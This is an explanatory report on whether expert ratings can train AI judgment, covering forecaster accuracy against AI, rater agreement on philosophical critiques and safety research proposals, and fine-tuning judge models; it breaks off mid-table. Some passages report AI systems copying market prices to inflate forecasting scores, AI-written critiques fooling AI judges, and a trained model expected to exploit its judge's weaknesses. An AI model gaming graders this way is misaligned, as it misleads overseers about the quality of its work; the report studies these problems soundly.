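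The experts gave nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did to an event that occurred, but both groups thought it unlikely. There were few questions about AI, and they all depended on the same unexpectedly fast progress, so the experts' lead may amount to only one instance of being less wrong. Still, specialists ought to do better in cases like this, because superforecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, which fails when a trend breaks.

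### AI forecasters have caught up

Developers can now compare both groups with AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly has ten of its best human forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as AI systems before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots has done against the Pros. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros were ahead.

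| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with how much scores vary from question to question (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the two teams are equal, but the human advantage is clearly no longer as large as it was in 2025. People did a little better in the individual rankings, where pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

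A second test, ForecastBench, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it to compare AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated from public data and questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often involve one-off events.

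Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company, which sells superforecasts, objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The institute warns that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare scores from the two years becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. In an earlier round, one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

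Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they had been given. Copying that price may inflate the AI systems' scores on market questions, but the results on those questions don't show that people have extra insight either. The Metaculus results are better evidence on the main point because the Pros there are current, so nobody has to adjust for a two-year gap.

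On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. If ordinary domain experts are no better than these forecasters, a diplomat grading an AI's claim that a truce has a 70% chance of lasting ninety days may well know less about the truce's chances than the AI does.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, still thinks that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's. But human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, and an AI can simply do the analysis. In one case, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents. On this view, AI can match the best forecasters without matching their judgment, so forecasting accuracy is an imperfect test of judgment.

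### When experience teaches

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) offers an explanation of why some experts deserve more trust than Tetlock's. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent a career studying errors in judgment, wrote it with Gary Klein, who had studied fireground commanders whose quick decisions were often very good. They looked for where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain regular patterns that connect what the expert can see to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's own confidence is a poor sign of whether these conditions hold.

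James Shanteau had reached a compatible view in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers did not. Shanteau attributed the difference mainly to the task. Experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when similar problems recur, when they can break a problem into parts and when they find out about their mistakes.

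These conditions sort some familiar tasks roughly as follows:

| Task | Are there regular patterns to learn? | How good is the feedback? | What to expect from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, a few days ahead | Yes | Clear, within days | Well-calibrated forecasts |
| Chess | Yes | Clear, within the game | Excellent judgment, even at speed |
| Medical diagnosis | Often | Quick in some specialties, rare in others | Good where doctors learn what became of the patient |
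| Geopolitics | Weak and changeable | Slow, and open to dispute | Little better than simple rules, unless someone keeps score |
| Moral advice | Disputed | No event settles who was right | No agreed way to measure accuracy |

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals that researchers have studied, on a par with bridge players. Tetlock and Gardner credit the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after prompt feedback. But calibration is knowing how much one knows, so a well-calibrated expert may still know little. Weather forecasts, for example, are of little use beyond about a week.

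Judgment in geopolitics can improve. The IARPA tournament gave forecasters precise questions and regular scores, and Tetlock and colleagues report that the forecasters' overconfidence fell to about the level of weather forecasters'. The experts in the 2005 study did poorly partly because their jobs had never given them this kind of feedback.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and the hunches came true because the examinations spread the disease. A diplomat who always advises against truces gets similarly misleading feedback, because the wars continue and seem to confirm that the enemy never wanted peace. People who give moral advice do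 get feedback, but they learn from it only whether the advice was welcome.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A diplomat may have negotiated forty agreements and found out soon after each one which wordings the other side would exploit, but have seen only three ceasefires collapse, for three unrelated reasons. The diplomat would then be good at judging whether draft A's terms have a loophole but poor at judging whether the truce will last until spring.

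### Does a poor forecaster make a poor rater?

Critics of expert ratings can argue from Tetlock's results that people who forecast hardly better than chance should not teach judgment to an AI. The argument is partly sound, because some ratings depend on forecasts. Draft A recommends the truce on the grounds that observers will detect any rearmament, and draft B recommends refusal on the grounds that the enemy will attack in the spring. Anyone who rates the drafts partly on those predictions is also forecasting, and will be no more accurate than usual.

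The faults that spoiled the experts' forecasts could also spoil their ratings. Tetlock studied how experts treated new evidence, which is close to a direct test of rating. Both foxes and hedgehogs applied lower standards to information that supported their views than to information that contradicted them, questioning its authenticity and the motives behind it only when it was unwelcome. Hedgehogs, who were the worse forecasters, did this more. They said that challenges to established knowledge deserve tougher scrutiny, which is reasonable, but LeCompte reports that they were also less responsive than foxes to the quality of the challenging evidence.

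But people can reason well and still forecast badly. A statistician can't predict where a roulette ball will land but can recognise a foolish bet. Tetlock and Gardner stress how much of politics is similarly unpredictable. Analysts knew for years that Tunisia and Egypt might see unrest, but nobody could have known that one fruit seller's protest would set it off. Someone who failed to predict the Arab uprisings could still have marked down an analyst for promising another decade of calm in a memo, since no one could be sure of it.

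Rating also requires less of an expert than forecasting does. In the earlier table, the expert who said 80% lost to the chimp purely through overconfidence. Suppose this expert instead has to choose between two drafts, one predicting the favoured outcome and the other predicting one of the alternatives. When one of the drafts turns out to be right, the expert picks it two times out of three, because the favoured outcome happens twice as often as either alternative. The expert who said 50% does exactly as well, because the choice depends only on how the experts rank the outcomes. Overconfidence does no harm to this ranking, but it could still do harm if the first expert prefers drafts that sound equally confident.

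Good advice also requires much besides accurate prediction. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock described political experts as very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting. A minister needs all of those things from an adviser. Raters also have the argument in front of them, whereas Collins notes that the experts in the 2005 study were filling in a survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads.

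One of Tetlock's experiments counts against relying on foxes as raters to solve the problem. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. When he divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving election results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely to the experts, and the foxes, who were more open-minded, found it easier to imagine all of the scenarios.

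The effect was stronger for specialists than for dilettantes. LeCompte points out that experts who construct intricate scenarios are therefore likely to be the most convincing, whether or not they are accurate. A language model can produce any number of such scenarios. If draft B described six vivid ways in which the truce could collapse, it might most impress the diplomats with the best forecasting records. The experiment measured the probabilities that experts gave to scenarios, not the marks they would give to advice, but a diplomat who finds a collapse more likely has an obvious reason to rate draft B higher.

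The 2022 tournament shows another limit on what forecasting records can settle. It rewarded participants for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so everyone had a reason to judge arguments carefully. Experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved. But the Longterm Wiki puts the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters' at 0.38%, and reports that months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap. At least one group was giving the other's arguments too much or too little weight, but their similar accuracy on short-range questions can't show which.

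A more direct test would have the same experts forecast one set of events and rate other people's arguments about another. Once both sets resolved, researchers would check whether the better forecasters had also preferred the arguments that led to accurate conclusions. Tetlock and colleagues proposed something similar for science, in which researchers would predict which published findings will hold up when someone repeats the experiment. An opinion about another person's work could then be checked, as it can be when journal editors rank research pitches. The lawyers whom Yang and colleagues tested picked the piece of work that was meant to be better about 67% of the time, so professionals can beat chance at rating, but the result doesn't show whether the best forecasters among them would also have been the best raters.

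For now, a poor forecasting record is a good reason to discount a diplomat's view on whether the truce will hold, but a much weaker reason to discount the same diplomat's complaint that draft B leaves out the option of sending observers.

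## How far do experts agree when they rate judgment?

A developer can find out whether a second panel would share the diplomats' preference for draft A, even though no later event will show whether that preference was right. If similar panels often disagree, a reward model fitted to one panel's choices is largely learning the habits of those raters. Two research teams have measured such agreement on questions with no answer key. One had people rate philosophical arguments, and the other had researchers compare proposals for work on AI safety.

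### Rating arguments one quality at a time

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of 951 critiques to apply their idea of rating arguments instead of conclusions. Each critique targets one of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety, and raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the original text would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
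| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements are true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength times centrality and adjusting for insight, errors and writing |

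If the product of a critique's strength and centrality is 0.25, a reader who began fully convinced by the original text should lose a quarter of that confidence. Only reasons count towards strength, so a critique that merely reports that most philosophers reject a view gets a strength of 0.

One text in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique locates the "ought" in the second premise, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.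 The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, so the mistake is easy to make, but all three human raters avoided it.

Emery Cooper, the lead author, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The other five raters covered between 25 and 211 each, so the dataset is mostly one person's judgment with other people's as a check. To measure how far two raters differ on a critique, Cooper and colleagues calculate a loss, a weighted average of the gaps between their scores:

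loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead-weight gap + 0.05 × single-issue gap

A score of zero means perfect agreement. If the reference rater finds a critique very unclear, only the overall and clarity gaps count. The formula multiplies strength by centrality because raters often can't tell the two apart. Suppose someone criticizes a voting system for failing a test that turns out not to matter. A rater could call this a failed attack on something central or a successful attack on something trivial, and the product is low either way.

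| Rater compared with Cooper | Critiques both rated | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The human raters agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, with losses 22% to 33% lower. That gap was already modest, and GPT-5, the best model in the September 2025 comparison, is now well behind the best models.

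The dataset may also make agreement look easier than it is. AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Two raters who both distrust the style of a language model would agree about many of these critiques without following the argument, and a judge model trained on the ratings could learn the same shortcut.

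### Seven hours of discussion

Cooper and colleagues then had more people rate the same 52 critiques. Four raters scored all of them, a fifth scored 43, and a sixth, Lukas Finnveden, scored 23. They first worked without seeing each other's scores. Then they discussed and revised the scores in two meetings totaling seven or eight hours, and also in writing. Raters were supposed to change a score only for a reason about the argument itself, never because they were outnumbered.

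On the critiques that all six people rated, each person's first scores had a loss of between 0.064 and 0.149 against the group's eventual average. After discussion, the range was 0.044 to 0.065. GPT-5's loss against the same average was 0.153, about the same as that of the person whose first scores were furthest from it. The comparison slightly favours the people, because their own scores are part of the average.

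Discussion may not explain all of the improvement in agreement. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked nearly all of these ratings, which cut the loss against the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. AI judges' verdicts were available during the recheck, but they seemed to help little compared with the rechecking itself. Much of the initial disagreement was evidently carelessness. This is good for developers, because asking one diplomat to reread two drafts costs less than convening six diplomats.

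Large disagreements most often arose because raters had understood the text or the critique differently. Raters also differed over how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation, and sometimes over whether a line of argument was right. Disagreements about correctness were often trivial, because someone had misjudged by eye what share of the statements were true. Strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 were hard to set precisely, and raters who differed by less than 0.3 in that range sometimes couldn't find any reason for it.

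Discussion brought the vast majority of large disagreements down to a gap of 0.3 or less. Three stayed large:

- Two sides each continued to find the other's reading of a text implausible.
- One text argued that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only active interference can make someone unfree. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth, and called it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the comparison.
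- Another text called for the state to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters gave it anything from 0.13 to 0.70, because they disagreed about whether the text had already allowed for such an obvious objection.

Two of the freedom scores show how large these gaps are. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, 0.30 for strength and 0.34 for correctness, while Oesterheld gave it 0.78, 0.83 and 0.95. With a small difference over clarity included, the formula gives a loss of about 0.40, nearly three times the average between those two raters. Diplomats rating the ceasefire drafts could easily disagree in the same way. They may differ over how much a dead soldier should count against a weaker position in the spring, or over whether draft B's author had already considered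 and dismissed sending observers.

Still, three unresolved cases out of 52 is a good result for philosophy. It is less clear whether other raters would agree as often. Four of the six raters had helped create the dataset, and people who talk for seven hours may converge on a view that another group would have rejected.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) dealt with that problem by comparing people who had not discussed the proposals with each other. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks.

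Four researchers rated each set of three proposals. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher) and described their confidence about the set as weak, medium or strong. They then split into pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. They had about six minutes per proposal to rate it alone and another four to discuss it.

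Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The study's main finding is that agreement rose from 53% to 68% when researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague and only the judgments they were strongly confident in afterward were counted. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which went from 53% to 49%. Counting only strongly confident judgments, without discussion, raised it to just 59%.

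This makes some sense, because a person who has just defended a view to a colleague knows better how well supported it is. But the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points, and the rise from 59% could be luck. Baig and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that discussion helps. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the gain doesn't come just from pooling two opinions. All seven researchers who gave strongly confident judgments after discussion also agreed with outsiders more often on those judgments than on their solo ratings, though for four of the seven this is based on four comparisons or fewer.

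The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In another 5% they disagreed about how well a proposal had to answer the question. Discussion can resolve most of these disagreements. But in 23% of cases the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. About 19% had other causes.

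An experiment could in principle settle disagreements about whether a technique will work, but not disagreements about how much weight to give different considerations. A panel of diplomats would presumably disagree more about weight, since the ceasefire involves more conflicting values than a four-month research project does.

### What the filters leave out

Even 68% agreement is low for a test that treats the researchers' choices as correct answers, so Baig and colleagues then kept only the comparisons where the researcher who supplied the answer had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Agreement rose to 83%, but on only 18 comparisons.

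To get more pairs, they also matched proposals from different sets. Often no single outsider had scored both, so they drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other pair and checked which was higher. The scores matched the researcher's choice 79% of the time. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so they capped appearances at ten, which left 92 pairs. After they excluded seven ties, the match rate was 77%.

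The 77% figure may be too low, because drawing the two scores from different people adds noise when some researchers mark more harshly than others. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The figure may also be too high. Which pairs the cap removed was partly arbitrary, and other ways of choosing them gave agreement from 70% to 82%. Without the four proposals that appeared most often, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs was about 70%. Agreement was also much lower on 24 more sets of proposals that Baig and colleagues produced in a slightly different way and had four of the ten researchers rate.

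More importantly, the 77% applies only to cases that passed the filters. The final test includes just 50 of the 135 proposals. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, and four supplied none, because they were never strongly confident after discussion or never scored proposals far enough apart. If a diplomat gave draft A a 4 and draft B a 3, with medium confidence, these rules would discard the comparison. A minister with two competent advisers mostly faces close decisions like that one. Training on the filtered pairs might teach a model to tell a good proposal from a poor one, but it would teach the model little about choosing between two good ones.

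Filtering still makes sense for training, because pairs on which experts agree barely more than chance would mostly add noise. But the 53% is the better measure of how well these researchers agree about research proposals in general.

### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate of 53% sounds as if the researchers know nothing, but they could know more than that. Suppose there is a right answer for each pair of proposals, two raters each find it with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

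agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives a = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)). If agreement is 77%, each rater is right about 87% of the time. The last column below shows the result for a majority vote of five raters under the same assumptions.

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each rater | Accuracy of a five-person majority |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 72% |
| 68% | 80% | 94% |
| 77% | 87% | 98% |

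On these assumptions, expert ratings can still be useful when agreement is weak, because a developer can improve accuracy by adding raters. For example, Yang and colleagues tested lawyers who were 67% accurate. At that accuracy, two lawyers with independent errors would agree on only 56% of pairs, yet the lawyers' combined choices came close to the intended ranking.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, however. The equation has a second solution, in which each rater is right only 13% of the time and the two still agree 77% of the time. It is usually safe to assume that experts do better than chance, but we can't confirm it from the agreement rate.

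Shared errors are a more realistic worry. Suppose all the diplomats trained in the same foreign ministry and learned there that enemy offers are ruses, and this belief leads them all to the wrong answer in 30% of cases. In the other 70%, they err independently and are each right about 79% of the time. Two of them will agree in all of the first group of cases and about 67% of the second, or 77% overall. But each diplomat is right only a little over 55% of the time. A majority of five is right about 66% of the time, and no panel of any size from that ministry can do better than 70%.

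A developer who saw only the 77% agreement rate couldn't tell this ministry from one whose diplomats are right 87% of the time. The ten researchers in *TASTE* came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they had probably read many of the same papers and picked up some of the same expectations. Their discussions exposed differences in their expectations, but if they all shared a mistaken one, they would have agreed and nobody would have counted it as a problem.

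The calculation also assumes that all raters are equally accurate, but the test takes its answers from the most confident raters. If those answers were all correct, the outsiders would be right 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues use the figure this way when they call it expert accuracy. If both groups were equally accurate, each would be right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on the test, because 13% of the test's answers would be wrong.

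### How AI models compare

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models, along with the instructions that the human raters had received.

| Share of the researchers' choices matched | Models |
|---|---|
| 58–60% | Fable 5 (60%), Kimi K3 (59%), Grok 4.5 (58%) |
| 54–56% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (56%), Opus 4.8 (55%), Opus 4.5 (54%) |
| 48–52% | Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max (52%), Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 (51%), Opus 4.7 (49%), three versions of GPT-5.6 (48%) |
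| 41–46% | GLM 5.2 (46%), Opus 4.6 (45%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (41%) |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking means little, and only Fable 5 could be distinguished from chance, narrowly. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people, because Fable 5 already agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

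The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, so it may not show that models lack research judgment. The 77% describes researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and the models had no such discussion. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers who saw a two-point gap between proposals from different sets agreed with outsiders 59% of the time, about the same as Fable 5's score. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different pairs.

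Some of the models' errors also came from misunderstanding the instructions. Raters were supposed to give little weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, because all the proposals answered it well enough. The models still gave this too much weight when both proposals addressed the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

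Other disagreements look more like differences in values. When Baig and colleagues asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more important, the answers correlated strongly with the models' own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The models' judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with most of the models' own. So the models could partly recognise what the researchers liked, but mostly didn't choose on that basis. The researchers themselves disagreed about whether novelty deserves that much weight.

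*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by experimental results instead of anyone's opinion. The models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Skill at choosing the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one may not carry over to judging a one-page proposal. The answers in *TASTE* may also partly reflect the tastes of a few researchers, which a capable model has no particular reason to share. Carrying out some of the proposals would help distinguish these explanations.

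Developers already use ratings like these to measure progress. Anthropic, for example, gives the rated-arguments dataset 60% of the weight in its index of models' conceptual reasoning. As models approach the limit set by human disagreement, higher scores on such an index will increasingly reflect better imitation of the raters, including their mistakes.

### Agreement in other professions

Clinicians seem to agree more often than safety researchers do about unfiltered answers, but the rates aren't directly comparable because chance agreement differs. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that mental health professionals agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Chance agreement there depends on how many replies the clinicians approve. If each approved 70% of replies at random, two of them would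 still agree 58% of the time. In *TASTE*, chance agreement is 50%, because raters choose between two proposals.

The scale used in the study of empathic messages corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. When chance agreement is 50%, the score is twice the agreement rate minus one.

| What people rated | Agreement, with chance at 0 |
|---|---|
| Safety proposals, first impressions | 0.06 |
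| Safety proposals, strongly confident after discussion | 0.36 |
| Safety proposals, the 92 selected pairs | 0.54 |
| Mental health replies, if each clinician approved 70% | 0.31 to 0.45 |
| Empathic messages, crowd workers against experts | 0.33 (median) |

The last two rows are only roughly comparable with the others. The clinicians' figures depend on an assumed approval rate, and the empathy study compared experts with crowd workers instead of with each other. The empathy study's results also varied widely with the quality being rated, so a single number for expert agreement in a field can hide large differences between qualities. A developer would do better to measure agreement separately for each quality the experts rate. For example, diplomats might agree closely on whether a draft considers the obvious options but hardly at all on whether its recommendation is wise.

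### When raters learn to agree about wisdom

Psychologists who study wisdom have been getting raters to agree about it for decades. In one dilemma from the Berlin tradition, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained raters give low scores to people who flatly refuse to consider the idea. People who ask whether the girl is terminally ill, or lives somewhere with different customs, score higher because they consider context and how people's values differ.

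Raters who have studied the same manual can rate judgment quite consistently, but the reliability figure for a panel often describes its average score, which is steadier than any one rater's. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, averaging five raters gives a reliability of 0.83, and averaging ten gives 0.91. (For n raters with a correlation of r between any two, the formula is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).) A panel can therefore have a reliability of 0.9 even if its members give the same answer rather different scores.

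Training also changes what the agreement means. When two untrained raters independently call a response wise, that is some evidence that they noticed the same quality in it, whereas agreement between trained raters shows mainly that people can learn to spot the features the manual describes. This is useful, since a reward model can't learn a standard that nobody applies consistently. But trained raters could also agree on a high score for a participant who has learned to mention cultural differences in every answer.

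The choice of rating manual matters as much as the raters' skill. A panel trained on the Berlin model and a panel trained on Sternberg's balance theory could each agree perfectly among themselves and still give the same ceasefire draft opposite marks.

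## Can a small number of expert ratings train a model?

Experts can rate only a limited number of answers, even if they agree perfectly. Cooper and colleagues report that rating one critique of a short text takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, one expert would need about 160 hours to rate the 951 critiques in their original dataset. At the same pace, rating 100,000 answers, roughly the number Ye and Benton needed to train a model directly on an expert's scores, would take one expert more than eight years of full-time work. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques by August 2026, but Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of them.

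Developers therefore leave most of the rating to a reward model that imitates the expert. The reward model has to stay accurate while they train another model to get high scores from it, which is hard because that training changes the answers being rated.

### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), a research team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on expert ratings from Cooper's dataset. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. AI judges usually write out their reasoning before giving a rating. To teach that directly, the team would have needed experts to write out good reasoning for every critique, but the dataset consists mostly of numbers, so they had the model give only a single digit from 0 to 9.

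A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the team could calculate a rating by averaging the digits, weighted by their probabilities. If 6 has a probability of 20%, 7 has 50% and 8 has 30%, the rating is 7.1. The same critique always gets the same rating, whereas ratings based on written reasoning vary from one attempt to the next. Training moved the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less than large ones. This makes sense because the expert's ratings are uncertain.

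The team measured how well the judge ranked critiques of the same text. For each pair of critiques, the error is zero if the judge matches the expert's order. If the judge reverses that order, the error is the gap between the expert's two scores, so ranking a 0.43 above a 0.45 gives an error of only 0.02, while ranking a 0.1 above a 0.9 gives an error of 0.8. On the original dataset, Cooper and colleagues found an average error of 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5.

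The team divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. Every time, the trained judge made smaller errors on the test critiques than the untrained model did. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that wrote out its reasoning, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one of the five splits, the team also tried training for longer:

| Training | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
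|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 passes through 343 critiques | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 passes through 262 critiques | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Twelve passes cut the English error by about half, even though the team had set aside a quarter of the training texts to monitor progress. The error on new critiques kept falling even as the judge came to reproduce its training ratings almost exactly, which is often a sign that a model has memorised its examples and will do badly on new ones. The longer run covers only one split, so it needs repeating. Still, a few hundred ratings were enough to make this model much better at imitating one expert.

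### What did the judge learn?

Most of the improvement came from critiques that deserved low scores, and AI models had written most of those. The team looked more closely at critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Share it rated 0.9 or higher | Share the trained judge rated 0.9 or higher |
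|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The team suggests as one explanation that the untrained model treated fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. If so, anyone who used an untrained model to grade the ceasefire drafts would reward polished writing, and fine-tuning on expert ratings would be a cheap way to reduce the problem.

The other explanation is how the critiques were selected. Cooper and colleagues had AI models write many critiques and had their best AI judges rate them. They then picked from the critiques that the judges disagreed about or rated highly, sometimes by mistake. A worthless AI-written critique was therefore more likely to enter the dataset if it could fool an AI judge, while human-written critiques weren't selected this way. The team considers this selection fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques for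 their ability to fool Qwen in particular.

An expert could help separate these explanations by rating a random sample of AI-written critiques that no judge had filtered. If the untrained model still overrated the worthless ones more than it overrates people's, selection couldn't fully explain the difference. Neither explanation accounts for the model's average rating of 0.62 for people's worthless critiques. Its ratings were simply too high. Ratings in the dataset average only a little over 0.3, so a judge that had learned only to give lower ratings would also have stopped giving 0.9s. The drop in ranking error is better evidence of learning, because lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

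The trained judge might also have learned to mark down anything that reads like AI. To test this, the team had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques, and it still did better than the untrained model. This rules out mere memorisation of wording. But a rewritten critique makes the same points in the same order, so the judge could still recognise the kinds of objection that AI models tend to raise. The untrained model's ratings hardly changed when the wording did, which is slight evidence that style had not misled it, although the rewrites may have been just as fluent as the originals.

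The Mandarin results were less consistent. On two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse than the untrained model. The team may have stopped training too early, since in the longer run the Mandarin error ended up almost as low as the English error.

The team has not yet used the judge to train a model to reason. They call this a natural next step and expect the trained model to exploit weaknesses in the judge. So far, the judge has only rated critiques that were not written to get high ratings from it.

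### Training a model against an imitation

Ye and Benton have tried that step on other tasks, using a stronger AI model in place of the human expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for AI safety research proposals and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans. The grader wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan and gave it a score out of 100. In both tasks, a copy of the smaller model imitated the expert.

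Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the full gap and report what percentage of it each cheaper method recovered. For example, a 19.5-point gain on the stories would count as recovering 50%.

In one method, the expert AI turned ten of its gradings at a time into a marking guide for the imitation. For the stories, Ye and Benton produced twenty guides and kept the three that led the imitation's ratings to track the expert's best. They trained the writer for 50 steps at a time and then had the expert grade about 100 new stories. When the expert's scores fell, they stopped training, collected fresh gradings of the writer's latest stories, and produced new guides. They had to catch the fall early because it was hard to reverse. Most of the gradings went on this checking and on choosing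 between guides, which took 800 gradings, compared with ten for writing a guide.

Their other main method fine-tuned the imitation on the expert's gradings and updated it every few hundred steps.

| How the imitation learned | Gap recovered: stories | Gap recovered: research plans |
|---|---|---|
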